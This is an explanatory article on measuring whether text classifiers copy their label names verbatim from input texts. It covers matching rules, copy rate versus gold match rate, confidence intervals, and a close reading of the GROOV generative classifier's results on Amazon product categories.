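# Testing whether a text classifier copies its labels from the input

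## Text classifiers, label names and two kinds of copying

Text classification means assigning one or more labels to a text based on its content. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026), a benchmark of 22 datasets, lists the main uses: sorting news articles by topic, judging the sentiment of product reviews, detecting what a chatbot user wants, and recognising emotions in messages to mental-health services.

Every label's name, such as "table tennis" or "depression", consists of ordinary words that can also appear in the text. When they do, the classifier may have reached a correct label from the content as a whole, or the appearance of the name may have been enough. Whether anyone can tell which happened depends first on how the classifier produces its output, because some classifiers never handle label names.

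### Classifiers with a fixed list of labels

In the notation of *TextReasoningBench* (2026), a classifier maps a text x to one label in the set {1, …, C}, where C is the number of labels. A conventional classifier represents labels only as these numbers, and a lookup list outside the model converts them to names for the reader, such as 7 to "football".

Clarke, Heng and colleagues (2023), in *Label Agnostic Pre-training for Zero-shot Text Classification*, set out how such a model computes its answer. An encoder, which is a neural network that turns text into numbers, cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The model pools these into a single vector h for the whole text. An output layer holds a grid of weights W with one row per label, and multiplying row c by h gives a score z_c for label c. The softmax function then turns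 the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

With three labels, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier predicts the label with the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the gold label, the one marked as correct in the dataset.

This calculation doesn't use the words of the label name. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) adapted two existing encoders to the emotions joy, sadness, anger and fear by replacing each encoder's output layer with a new one that had four outputs. If someone renamed "fear" to "cheese" in such a model's lookup list, the model would still return the same numbers for the same texts. Clarke and colleagues point out that adding a new label to this kind of model means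 retraining it or building a mapping from the old labels to the new one.

A classifier of this kind cannot output strings, so it cannot copy one from the text. But if most of the football articles in the training data contain the word "football", training will tend to produce weights that raise the score for class 7, the football class, whenever the word occurs. Texts containing "football" then get the label "football", which looks like copying. The label's name is one cue among many, however, and "goalkeeper" or "offside" may affect the score more. Deleting the label name from the text is therefore a sensible test here too, but it measures reliance on a learned cue rather than copying.

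### Models that choose among label names

Other classifiers take the label names as part of their input. In one design, the model takes the text and one label name and outputs the probability that they belong together. A program repeats this for every label and picks the one with the highest probability. An older variant turns the name into a sentence, such as "This text expresses joy", and the model predicts whether the sentence follows from the text. Another design computes a vector for the text and one for each name, then picks the name whose vector is closest to the text's. Because the names are input, users can add a label by typing its name, without needing a new output layer.

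Large language models are given the label names in a prompt, which is the text the model has to continue. For any run of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token that might come next. For example, the prompt in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) contains an instruction to classify the text as one of the following categories, and then 14 German names, including the words for "clay rock", "public participation" and "exclusion criteria".

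A program can get a label out of such a model in more than one way. It can let the model write a reply and look for a label name in it. Piccolo and colleagues did this with two language models, and accepted a reply as valid only if it named exactly one of the four emotions. Or it can skip the reply and compare how probable each name is as a continuation of the prompt, a method called label scoring. For a name made up of tokens t_1 to t_m the score is

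score = log p(t_1 | prompt) + log p(t_2 | prompt, t_1) + … + log p(t_m | prompt, t_1, …, t_(m−1))

Every term is zero or negative, so long names tend to score lower. A common remedy is to divide by m, which gives the average per token. A third possibility, constrained decoding, lets the model write but blocks every token that would lead to a label not on the list.

Since the autumn of 2026, several companies have offered this kind of choice as a product. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced the general release of one such service in October. The user sends a question with a fixed list of options, and the service returns a probability for each. Piccolo and colleagues call these systems decision models and note that the providers of the closed ones, including OpenAI, do not document the mechanism. These systems may or may not use label scoring, but in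 either case they receive the option names as text.

The class name gives all of these models information about the class. *Text Classification Using Label Names Only* (2020) describes how people understand a class name by linking it to related words. A language model has learned many of the same links from its training text, such as those between "fear" and "terrified" or "dread". Replacing the four emotion names with arbitrary codes, without descriptions, leaves the model with no statement of what the classes are.

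The name also gives the classifier an easier way to choose a label, because the same string may appear in both the list of options and the text. Every label name is in the prompt's list for every text, whether the label is right or wrong, so its presence there is not evidence of copying. A test for copying should instead look for a verbatim match, where the name occurs in the text to be classified as the same sequence of words, after a stated normalisation such as lower-casing.

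### Models that write labels freely

Some models generate labels instead of choosing them from a list. *Open Vocabulary Extreme Classification Using Generative Models* (Simig, Petroni and colleagues, 2022) describes one for catalogues with thousands or more categories, where editors keep adding new categories and no list stays complete. The model takes a document and generates labels one token at a time, computing the probability of the next token given the document and all the tokens generated so far, p(y_i | X, y_1, …, y_(i−1)). A special token separates the labels, and a program splits the output at these separators to get the predicted labels.

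Such a model learns from training examples what labels look like, but it is not restricted to the labels in those examples. It can write a category that is not in the catalogue, or a string that is not a category at all. It can also reproduce a phrase from the document token for token, which is copying in the literal sense. The copy rate is the share of predicted labels that appear verbatim in the text they were predicted for.

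### Copying from memory

A different failure is copying from the training examples. A model that has memorised an example can return its label when the same or nearly the same text appears in the test, whatever the label's wording. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to a pupil who has learned the history book by rote and does well in a multiple-choice exam. The remedy is to look for overlap between training and test data. Piccolo and colleagues reduced every text to a key by lower-casing it and removing digits, punctuation, symbols and emoji. Where they split the training and test data themselves, they kept all texts with the same key on one side. This check is harder with large language models. Aarab warns that public test datasets may be in the pretraining corpora, the huge and only partly documented text collections from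 which these models first learn. A label that occurs in none of the examples used to train a classifier may therefore still have appeared next to the same product description in its pretraining text. Each failure needs its own test, because removing duplicates does not prevent copying from the input, and deleting the label name from the input may leave enough of a memorised text for the model to recall its label.

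### Generalisation and shortcuts

Generalisation is good performance on data not used in training. For example, a classifier trained on last year's news generalises if it sorts this week's news correctly. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish an easy form of generalisation from a demanding one. In the easy form, the test data come from the same source as the training data, usually because one collection was split at random. In the demanding form, the test data differ systematically from the training data, as when a classifier trained on newspaper articles has to sort radio transcripts.

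A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the test data but fails when the data change in ways that leave the right answer unchanged. In the standard example from Geirhos and colleagues, an image network appears to recognise cows but fails on a cow on a beach, because nearly all its training pictures of cows show them on grass. The equivalent in text would be a classifier that files every article containing the word "football" under football, including a review of a concert in a football stadium.

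Scores on a random split cannot reveal this, because the cue predicts the label as well there as it did in training. Relying on the label's name is not necessarily a shortcut, though. If only articles about football use the word "football", and this stays true of future articles, relying on it is good classification. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as the intended one depends on who is judging.

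### Labels and scores for one product

The remaining terms are easiest to see on a single case. Take an invented listing from an online shop:

*Table tennis set with two bats, six balls and a net that clamps to any dining table. Packs into its own bag.*

Its gold labels are "table tennis", "sports equipment" and "racket sports". A model that writes labels freely outputs "table tennis" and "dining table".

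A label is present if its name appears verbatim in the text, like "table tennis", and absent otherwise, like "sports equipment". It is unseen if it occurs in no training example. Suppose many training listings are labelled "sports equipment" or "dining table", but none are labelled "table tennis" or "racket sports". Then "table tennis" is unseen and present, while "racket sports" is unseen and absent. A model can produce an unseen label by copying only if the label is present.

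Precision is the share of predicted labels that are correct. Here one of two is, so precision is 1/2. Recall is the share of gold labels that the model found, here one of three, or 1/3. The F1 score is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.4. Simig and colleagues also compute precision and recall on unseen labels alone, by first striking every label that occurs in training from both the predictions and the gold labels. That leaves one prediction, "table tennis", which is correct, and two gold labels, so precision rises to 1 and recall to 1/2. These figures require the strings to agree exactly. A model that writes "Kids' books" where the catalogue has "Children's books" scores nothing for it.

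Macro-F1 computes F1 for each class separately and averages the results, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Suppose 90 of 100 reviews are positive and a classifier outputs "positive" every time. Its accuracy is 90 per cent, but its F1 is about 0.95 on the positive class and 0 on the negative, so its macro-F1 is 0.47. In one of the German datasets that Piccolo and colleagues use, fear is the gold label of 0.2 per cent of the texts. A classifier that never output "fear" would lose almost no accuracy on that dataset, but its macro-F1 over the four emotions could not exceed 0.75.

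### One correct label, three explanations

The model correctly labels the listing "table tennis", although no training example had that label. It may have generalised, or it may have copied the label from the input, since "table tennis" is the first phrase of the listing.

The model may have learned from the training examples that labels are often short noun phrases from the description, and simply copied one. Alternatively, it may have identified the game from the bats, the balls and the net, and would have named it even if the seller had not. It may also have combined the two, copying a string from the listing but using the rest of the content to choose which one. The listing offers several candidates, including "dining table", which would be a good category for some other product.

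All three readings fit the single event equally well, and it counts the same toward precision and recall under each. The readings predict different results when someone changes the listing or looks at other labels.

| Situation | Plain copying | Topic identified from the content | Copying guided by the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller writes "indoor game set" and leaves the bats, balls and net | "Table tennis" disappears | "Table tennis" remains | "Table tennis" disappears |
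| A listing for shoe storage mentions that it slides under a table tennis table | "Table tennis" is a likely output, though wrong | "Shoe storage" | "Shoe storage" |
| The right label is unseen and absent, like "racket sports" | The model never finds it | The model finds it some of the time | The model never finds it |
| A program with no model searches the listing for known label names | It does about as well as the model | It misses the absent labels that the model finds | It outputs "dining table" more often than the model does |

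The predictions in the table are tendencies. The first row is weaker than it looks because the words "table tennis" are good evidence of the topic, so a model that works from the content may also do worse without them.

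## How to count labels that appear in the input

If a classifier copies its labels, many of them will occur word for word in the texts it labelled, and a program can count how many do. The count needs only the texts, predictions and gold labels, so it works on saved results without access to the model. Small decisions about spelling and which text to search can change the result by several percentage points.

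### The procedure

1. For each document, take the text that the model had to classify, without the instructions around it.
2. Normalise the text and the label name in the same way. At a minimum, lower-case both and cut them into words at spaces and punctuation.
3. Slide the label along the text. Compare a label of k words with words 1 to k of the text, then with words 2 to k + 1, and so on to the end. If all k words agree at any position, record a match; otherwise record no match.
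4. Do this for every predicted label and every gold label, and note whether each prediction is correct.
5. Add up the results over all documents.

*Redefining Absent Keyphrases and their Effect on Retrieval Effectiveness* (Boudin and Gallina, 2021) includes a short program for the third step. Its labels are keyphrases, the short phrases that authors attach to a scientific paper to describe its content. The program puts a marker between a paper's title and its abstract so that no match can span the two. Without a marker, a shop listing whose title ends in "dining table" and whose description begins with "Tennis" would be counted as containing "table tennis". False matches can also form across a full stop once the program has removed the punctuation.

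Suppose a classifier outputs 200 labels for 50 documents, and 120 of them are correct. The documents also have 200 gold labels. The search gives these counts:

| | Match | No match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | a = 90 | b = 30 | 120 |
| Wrong predictions | c = 30 | d = 50 | 80 |
| All predictions | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Gold labels | g = 130 | h = 70 | 200 |

Six measures follow from them:

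| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Copy rate | (a + c) / (a + b + c + d) | 120/200 = 60% |
| Gold match rate | g / (g + h) | 130/200 = 65% |
| Precision of predictions with a match | a / (a + c) | 90/120 = 75% |
| Precision of predictions without a match | b / (b + d) | 30/80 = 37.5% |
| Recall on present gold labels | a / g | 90/130 = 69% |
| Recall on absent gold labels | b / h | 30/70 = 43% |

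The counts a and b serve for both precision and recall because a correct prediction is also one of the document's gold labels.

The copy rate is easy to confuse with the share of correct predictions that match, a / (a + b), which leaves out wrong predictions, including labels copied by mistake. That share is 75 per cent here, the same as the precision of the matching predictions, but only because the example happens to have 120 correct predictions and 120 matches. Anyone who reports that a certain percentage of labels came from the text should say whether the percentage refers to all predictions or only the correct ones.

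### Comparing the copy rate with the gold match rate

In the example, 65 per cent of the gold labels appear in the input text, so a classifier that made no mistakes would have a copy rate of 65 per cent however it chose its labels. The example classifier's copy rate is slightly lower, at 60 per cent, and does not by itself show that the classifier takes most of its labels from the text.

The gold match rate varies so much between datasets that a copy rate means little without it. *An Analysis of Datasets, Metrics and Models in Keyphrase Generation* (Boudin and Aizawa, 2025) lists the share of gold labels that do not appear in the input for ten datasets. This share runs from 2.7 per cent in DUC2001, a set of news articles, to 75.8 per cent in a set of posts from the social network Weibo, so the gold match rates are about 97 and 24 per cent. A copy rate of 60 per cent would be far below the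 gold match rate on the news articles and about two and a half times the gold match rate on the posts.

The rate also depends on who chose the labels. In *Extraction of Keyphrases from Text*, Turney (1997) found that the body of an average document contained 65 to 90 per cent of its author's keyphrases, depending on the collection. When professional indexers chose the phrases, relatively few appeared in the documents.

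Some models copy from the input far more often than the gold labels would suggest. Boudin and Gallina examined the top five phrases from two keyphrase models on a collection of scientific abstracts. For the first model, which had a built-in mechanism for copying words from its input, 96.9 per cent of the phrases occurred in the abstract, compared with 89.7 per cent for the second model and 61.9 per cent for the keyphrases chosen by the papers' own authors. In research on summaries, *Get To The Point* (2017) reports that a model copied whole sentences from the article 35 per cent of the time, against 1.3 per cent for the reference summaries.

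A copy rate close to the gold match rate does not rule out copying. In the example, both counts include the same 90 correct labels. The gold count also includes 40 labels that appear in the input but that the classifier missed, and the prediction count also includes 30 wrong labels that appear in the input. The 5-point difference comes entirely from those errors, so each rate would have the same value whether the classifier copied all 90 correct labels or none of them.

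Copying could explain the gap in recall, 69 against 43 per cent. Texts that name their topic may also be easier to classify for other reasons, such as being clearer or more typical, which would produce the same gap.

### Spelling and word boundaries

Catalogues often write labels as "Table Tennis" and descriptions as "table tennis", so the program misses the match unless it lower-cases both. Lower-casing can also create false matches, such as the country label "Turkey" matching a recipe for roast turkey.

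Simig and colleagues found that their model sometimes turned a phrase from the product description into its plural, as in "Kitchen Sinks". An exact comparison misses this match, although the model evidently took the phrase from the text. The usual remedy is to stem both the label and the text before comparing them, as keyphrase researchers commonly do. Stemming cuts the endings off words, so "neural network" and "neural networks" become the same string.

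Stemmers make errors of their own, as Turney found when comparing two widely used ones. The Lovins stemmer reduces both "police" and "policy" to "polic", so a text about school policy would match the label "police". The Porter stemmer keeps those two words apart, but it also separates "psychology" from "psychologist" and "belief" from "believes". Turney preferred the more aggressive Lovins stemmer for judging whether an extracted phrase was right. For measuring copying, it is safer to report the count with and without stemming, since the difference shows how many matches depend on stemming.

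**Accents.** A computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two look identical on screen but do not match until a program converts them to the same form. Stripping accents solves this but merges different words, such as the French "pêche" (fishing) and "péché" (sin), which both become "peche".

**Hyphens and digits.** The keyphrase program in *KEA* treats "cut-elimination" and "cut elimination" as equal, which is sensible for most labels. Boudin and Aizawa found more extensive clean-up in at least 30 of 50 papers on keyphrase models, which removed abbreviations in brackets from the gold labels, split the labels at every character that was not a letter, and replaced digits with a placeholder. Under these rules "il-17" and "il-22", two different signalling proteins, become one label. When Boudin and Aizawa rescored the outputs of three models, the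 clean-up raised F1 on present labels by 2.2 points with all predictions included and by 3.5 points with only the top five. Many of the papers did not mention this step, and it could be found only in their code.

A plain substring search finds "art" in "party" and, in an example from Boudin and Gallina, "supervised learning" in "unsupervised learning". Matching whole words prevents both errors, but in German it misses "Fußball" inside "Fußballspieler" (football player). Chinese has no spaces between words, so the result depends on the program used to split the text into words.

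Very short labels can match common words. For example, the label "IT", for information technology, matches nearly every English text after lower-casing because it becomes "it". Such labels need a case-sensitive search, or they should be excluded from the count and the exclusion reported.

### Labels of several words and synonyms

The procedure above requires the words of a label to be adjacent and in the right order. Turney applied the same condition, so "helicopter skiing" did not match "skiing helicopter". The condition excludes many accidental matches, such as a text that mentions a tennis court in one paragraph and a table in another. But it also misses labels that a model could build entirely from words in the text.

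Boudin and Gallina therefore divide absent labels by whether all, some or none of their words appear in the text. Their sample abstract states that a technique "enables metasearch systems to share information", and one of its gold labels is "Information Sharing". After stemming, both words occur in the abstract, but not as a phrase. In the collection they used for the comparison above, 8.1 per cent of gold labels were of this kind. Another 16.5 per cent had only some of their words in the text, and 13.5 per cent had none. Accepting words in any order would raise the gold match rate from 61.9 to 70 per cent.

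The effect can be larger. *Unsupervised Deep Keyphrase Generation* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that in Inspec, another set of scientific abstracts, 56.8 per cent of the absent labels had every word somewhere in the text. It makes sense to report such labels on their own line. Counting them as copies would exaggerate the evidence of copying, because ordinary words often occur together in a text by chance, while treating them as entirely new would overstate what the model added.

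A text can use a synonym for a label without containing the label itself, as when a listing for a "ping-pong set" is labelled "table tennis". In *Automatic Annotation of Multilingual Text Collections with a Conceptual Thesaurus*, Pouliquen, Steinberger and Ignat searched European Union documents for the official subject terms that indexers had assigned to them, and found 30.8 per cent of those terms. In further experiments, they reduced words to their dictionary forms, dropped very common words, and added the thesaurus's list of alternative terms, such as "banana" for "tropical fruit". These changes raised the figure to at most 39.8 per cent. The higher figure is a better estimate of how often a document names its subject in some form, but a worse measure of copying, because a model that reads "banana" and outputs "tropical fruit" has had to connect the two.

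### What counts as the input

If a program searches the whole prompt, including the list of options, the copy rate and the gold match rate are both 100 per cent, even for a blank document, and recall on absent labels becomes 0/0. The simplest way to restrict the search to the document is to save it as a separate string before inserting it into the prompt. If only the finished prompts survive, the program has to remove the instructions, the list of options and any solved examples before counting. The program should also count labels in the solved examples separately, because a classifier that repeats one is copying from the prompt but not from the document.

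The searched text should also be exactly the text that the model received. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2018) used questions from online forums as documents. Some questions ran to more than 10,000 tokens because they contained blocks of computer code, so the researchers cut the texts to 300 tokens for training and 1,000 for testing. A program that searched a full question could find a label at token 5,000 and count it as a match, even though the model never received that part of the text.

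The opposite mismatch occurs in *Keyphrase Generation Beyond the Boundaries of Title and Abstract* (2021), which gave its model extra sentences besides the title and abstract, up to 800 tokens in all. To keep the results comparable with earlier work, the paper still counted a label as absent if it was missing from the title and abstract. A phrase the model copied from the extra sentences would thus have counted as a success on absent labels.

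Even when labels are matched against the right text, long documents produce more matches than short ones. Turney estimates that a 10,000-word journal article contains about 2,500 different phrases after stemming, of which about six are the author's keyphrases. A label may match because it appears in a passing remark or a bibliography entry. Comparing copy rates between product listings and full articles is therefore misleading unless each rate is reported with the gold match rate for the same documents. Within one dataset, splitting the results by document length serves the same purpose.

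### Averaging by label or by document

The formulas above pool all labels, so a document with many predictions has more influence than a document with few. The alternative is to compute a rate for each document and average the rates, which gives every document equal weight. Suppose a classifier outputs nine matching labels for one document and a single non-matching label for another. The pooled copy rate is 90 per cent and the average by document is 50 per cent. Either method is acceptable if the gold match rate is computed the same way.

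Averaging precision and recall by document can leave out copying errors in documents that have no present labels. Yuan and colleagues average the scores for present labels only over documents that have at least one, which leaves 13,475 of their 16,000 forum questions. If a model wrongly copies a phrase from one of the other 2,525 questions, the error does not lower its score on present labels. The copy rate should include those questions because copying is most likely to go wrong there.

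Two details of scoring programs can also distort the count. Stemming may turn two predictions, such as "racket sport" and "racket sports", into the same label, in which case one should be removed. Some programs also pad short outputs with dummy labels that are always wrong, a practice that Boudin and Aizawa trace to 2019. If a model outputs three labels that all match the input and the program pads them to five, the copy rate falls from 100 to 60 per cent.

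### Softer measures of similarity

Exact comparison misses a label when the text contains a misspelling or a slightly different form. Edit distance offers some tolerance. It is the number of single characters that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. Simig and colleagues used it to compare predicted labels with gold labels, and accepted a pair if

edit distance < (length of the gold label) / 10 + 1.

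For "table tennis", which has 12 characters including the space, the limit is 2.2, so the rule allows two edits. To measure copying instead, a program can apply the same rule to the predicted label and every phrase of similar length in the document. This identifies "tabel tennis" as the source of "table tennis", but it also wrongly matches "hypotension" (low blood pressure) to "hypertension" (high blood pressure), which is two edits away. The rule allows one edit for a three-letter label, so "art" matches "arm" and "cart".

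Embedding similarity compares meaning instead of spelling. The program counts two strings as a match if their vectors are close enough. Simig and colleagues used BERTScore, a measure of this kind, with a threshold of 0.94 that they chose to agree with human judgements of whether a label was sensible. When they scored only the first unseen label the model predicted, recall on unseen labels was 6.6 per cent with exact comparison, 7.8 with edit distance and 8.1 with BERTScore, and precision was 8.3, 9.8 and 10.2 per cent respectively.

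Those gains are useful for judging whether a label is correct, where "Kids' books" should count as a version of "Children's books". Similarity of meaning doesn't help detect copying, because a classifier will output a label close in meaning to the text whether it identified the topic or copied a phrase. For example, "Racket sports" may be close to the phrase "table tennis" in a listing because the classifier identified the broader category.

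### An interval for the copy rate

The 50 documents in the example are a sample, and another 50 would have given a different copy rate. If all 200 predictions were independent of one another, the standard error, which measures how much the rate would typically vary between samples, would be

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.035.

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, here from 53 to 67 per cent.

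Predictions for the same document are usually not independent, because a listing that spells out its categories produces several matches at once. In the extreme case, where each document has four predictions and either all of them match or none do, there are really only 50 observations. The standard error is then 0.069 and the interval runs from 46 to 74 per cent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that covers the cases in between:

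SE_clustered = √(SE² + S / n²)

Each label's result is 1 for a match and 0 for none. To calculate S, we subtract the overall rate from each result, multiply the two differences for every ordered pair of labels from the same document, and add up the products. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the simple one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

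Miller considers resampling unnecessary for simple averages but allows it for more complicated estimates. The copy rate is a reasonable case for it, because the number of predictions usually varies from document to document. The method, known as the bootstrap, works as follows:

1. Draw 50 documents at random from the 50, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
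2. Keep all the predictions and gold labels of every document drawn, and compute the copy rate for this new set.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results.
4. Take the values that cut off the lowest and the highest 2.5 per cent as the ends of the interval.

It is essential to draw whole documents rather than single labels. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library with a function for this. If the classifier ran several times on each document, all of a document's runs should stay together in the draw. Near-identical documents, such as listings for one product in five colours, should also stay together.

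The same draws also give an interval for the difference between the copy rate and the gold match rate, which is usually the figure of interest. The program computes both rates on each drawn set and records the difference. This is better than comparing two separate intervals, because documents that name their topic tend to raise both rates together. Miller's formula for two results from the same items shows the gain:

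SE_difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂),

where r is the correlation between the two. In the example the difference is −5 points. Using the simple standard errors and no correlation, its interval runs from about −14 to +4 points. With a correlation of 0.5 it narrows to between −12 and +2. Zero lies inside both, so 200 predictions are too few to establish that this classifier outputs names from the text less often than the gold labels do.

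These intervals don't account for the choice of matching rule, which can change the result more than sampling error does. KP20k is a large collection of scientific abstracts with their authors' keyphrases. Yuan and colleagues lower-cased and stemmed its test set, searched for each label as a substring, and found 66,595 of 105,181 gold labels in the text, or 63.3 per cent. Boudin and Gallina compared whole words and reported 60.2 per cent for KP20k. Part of the gap may come from counting different documents. But with about 20,000 documents in the test set, sampling error is less than one percentage point either way, even if each document counts as a single observation.

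## An experiment with a classifier that invents its own labels

In 2022 Simig and colleagues at Meta AI compared their classifier's correct new labels with the product descriptions. About nine in ten were phrases from the description, sometimes made plural. The comparison covered only part of the model's output, so what it shows about copying depends on how the team built the model and the test.

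### The task and the model

The classifier, GROOV (short for "generative out-of-vocabulary"), writes labels freely and receives no list of them. The team named its task open vocabulary extreme classification, where "extreme" refers to the number of labels, which can exceed a million. In the older zero-shot version of the task, a model has no training examples for some labels but still receives their names.

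GROOV is a version of T5, a language model that takes in one text and writes another. The team further trained the base size of T5 on documents paired with their gold labels.

### Training on labels that have no order

A language model writes its output in sequence, whereas the gold labels of a document have no order. The table tennis listing has three gold labels, "table tennis", "sports equipment" and "racket sports", which can stand in six different orders. For each training example, Simig and colleagues drew one order at random, joined the labels with separators and trained the model to write the result. Averaged over the random orders π, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

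L = −E_π [log P(labels in order π | text)].

This still penalises good answers at the start of each label. Suppose the drawn order begins with "sports equipment", and the model gives a probability of 0.4 to "table" as the first token, 0.3 to "sports" and 0.2 to "racket". Each of these tokens leads to a gold label, but the ordinary loss rewards only "sports" and comes to −log 0.3 = 1.20. The team therefore replaced the softmax with a version they named multi-softmax:

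p_G = (sum of exp(z_i) over the tokens in G) / (sum of exp(z_i) over all tokens)

Here z_i is the model's score for token i, and G contains every token that could lead to a gold label not yet written. In the example, p_G is 0.9 and the loss falls to 0.11, so the model can start with any of the three labels.

Multi-softmax brought a modest gain on a collection of EU legal documents. On a measure that gives rare labels extra weight, it raised the precision of the top label from 50.2 to 52.6 per cent and left the figure for the top five almost unchanged. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Cluster-Guided Label Generation in Extreme Multi-Label Classification*, found that a similar model scored lower with shuffled labels than with labels sorted from most to least frequent. A random order probably makes it harder to learn which labels tend to occur together.

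### How the team made labels unseen

AmazonCat-13K is a collection of Amazon product descriptions with the shop's categories as labels. Every label in its test set also occurs in its training set, so it can't show whether a model invents labels. Simig and colleagues picked 1,000 labels at random and moved every training example with at least one of them to the test set. The new version, AmazonCat-OV, has about 1.1 million training examples and 0.4 million test examples.

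The move left 1,870 labels unseen instead of 1,000, because some labels occur only alongside others. For example, if every listing with the label "table tennis balls" also had the label "table tennis", moving the "table tennis" listings would remove both labels from training. The other 11,460 labels, about 86 per cent of the total, stayed in the training set, so the model had plenty of examples of how the shop words its categories, including its habit of using plurals.

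### Scores on the unseen labels

Simig and colleagues scored the first new label that the model wrote for each product, then up to three and up to five:

| New labels counted per product | Recall | Precision | Unseen labels produced at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 6.6% | 8.3% | 23.9% |
| Up to three | 7.3% | 3.1% | 25.8% |
| Up to five | 7.3% | 1.9% | 25.9% |

Recall hardly rises after the first label, so the model seldom added a second correct one. The fall in precision looks worse than it is because the calculation seems to divide by three or five even when the model wrote fewer new labels. Three times 3.1 and five times 1.9 both come to a little over 9, which fits this explanation.

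The last column is a measure that the team named novel label set recall. They describe it as the share of the test set's unseen labels that the model produced at least once. Their printed formula is different, because its numerator includes every new label the model wrote, right or wrong. Under that formula, a model that wrote 5,000 different nonsense strings would score 267 per cent. A formula that fits the description is

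(different unseen gold labels that the model produced) / (different unseen gold labels).

The description also fits the team's other figures. They separately report that the model correctly generated more than 400 different new categories, and 23.9 per cent of 1,870 labels is 447. If 447 were the total number of new strings, correct or not, nearly all of them would be correct, which is hard to reconcile with a precision of 8.3 per cent.

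This measure is much higher than ordinary recall because the model only has to get each label right once. A label that belongs to 300 products counts as produced even if the model writes it for only one of them.

### The comparison with the input texts

Simig and colleagues compared the correct new labels with the input descriptions by hand. In 89 per cent of cases, the label was a phrase from the description, either copied word for word, as with "London", "Table Tennis" and "Bartending", or made plural, as with "Sleeping Pads". The team describe this as a simple two-step strategy in which the model finds a phrase that could be a category, then copies it or makes it plural. They inferred the strategy from the descriptions and labels, without examining the model's internal workings.

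In the other 11 per cent, the model put together a label that did not appear in the text, such as "Wine Glasses", "Baby Food", "Patio Furniture Sets" or "Lens Accessories". Some of these labels may still consist entirely of words from the description, as "Wine Glasses" would in a listing for "glasses for red wine".

### New labels that people judged

An exact comparison with the gold labels counts a good label as wrong if the shop did not use it. Simig and colleagues therefore judged by hand the 142 new labels in a random sample of 100 predictions. They called a label sensible if it could safely serve as a label for the product, and informative if it also added something to the existing labels. They found 65 per cent sensible and 26 per cent both sensible and informative. With 142 labels, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of sensible labels is about 57 to 73 per cent.

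For a listing that begins "NARS Eyebrow Pencil", the model wrote "eyebrow pencils" and "eyebrow treatments", neither of which was a gold label. The reviewers judged both sensible and informative. The first is the plural of a phrase in the listing, but the word "treatment" does not appear there.

The mistakes are just as varied. For a cordless nailer, the model wrote "straight nails" and "ni-cad nails", which combine words from the product's title with the wrong noun. It labelled a birdhouse for purple martins "martini boxes", probably because "martin" occurs so often in the text. For one microphone it wrote "mono microphones", although "mono" does not appear in the description.

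### What the 89 per cent can support

The 89 per cent figure counts plurals as well as exact copies. Plurals could make up a large part of it, because product descriptions usually name the item in the singular and the shop's categories are often plural. The share of exact copies is therefore lower than 89 per cent by an unknown amount.

It also isn't a copy rate, because it leaves out the wrong labels. Suppose a model writes 1,000 new labels, 450 of them correct, and 400 of the correct ones match the text. The share among correct labels is 89 per cent, but the copy rate could be anywhere from 40 per cent, if none of the 550 wrong labels match, to 95 per cent, if all of them do. Some of GROOV's wrong labels, such as "mono microphones", were not copied, but Simig and colleagues did not count them.

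A more serious gap is the missing gold match rate for the unseen labels. If the percentages apply to all 447 labels that the model found, about 398 came from the text and 49 did not. The table shows what these numbers would mean under two assumptions about the 1,870 unseen labels, counting a label as present if it occurs in the text in the singular or the plural:

| Share of unseen labels present in the text | Present labels found | Absent labels found |
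|---|---|---|
| 50% | 398 of 935 (43%) | 49 of 935 (5%) |
| 89% | 398 of 1,664 (24%) | 49 of 206 (24%) |

Under the first assumption, the model was about eight times as successful when the text contained the label. Under the second, having the label in the text made no difference, and the 89 per cent would only reflect how the shop's categories and descriptions overlap. The published results do not show which assumption is closer to the truth.

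Nor did the team remove the matching phrases from the descriptions to see whether the model would still find the labels.

Even when the model copied, it had to choose which words to copy. The eyebrow pencil listing has 29 words, which gives 84 stretches of one, two or three words, among them "firm texture", "maximum control" and "frame the eyes". Picking "eyebrow pencil" takes some knowledge of what a product category is, which the model could have learned from its million training examples. The 89 per cent is therefore good evidence that GROOV's correct new labels mostly took their wording from the text, but much weaker evidence that the model ignored what the text was about.

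### Later classifiers that write their own labels

GROOV is small by today's standards, and the hand comparison covers one model on one shop's catalogue. Later teams have built other classifiers that write labels, but have mostly checked new labels against human judgement or lists of accepted terms. These checks do not show where the wording came from.

Jung and colleagues also started from T5. They grouped similar labels into clusters before training. One version of their model, XLGen, first writes the numbers of the clusters that fit a document, then uses them as extra input when it writes the labels. On a set of Wikipedia pages with user-chosen tags, this raised macro-F1 on unseen labels from 0.03 to 0.11. Three classifiers with fixed label lists scored zero because they cannot produce unseen labels.

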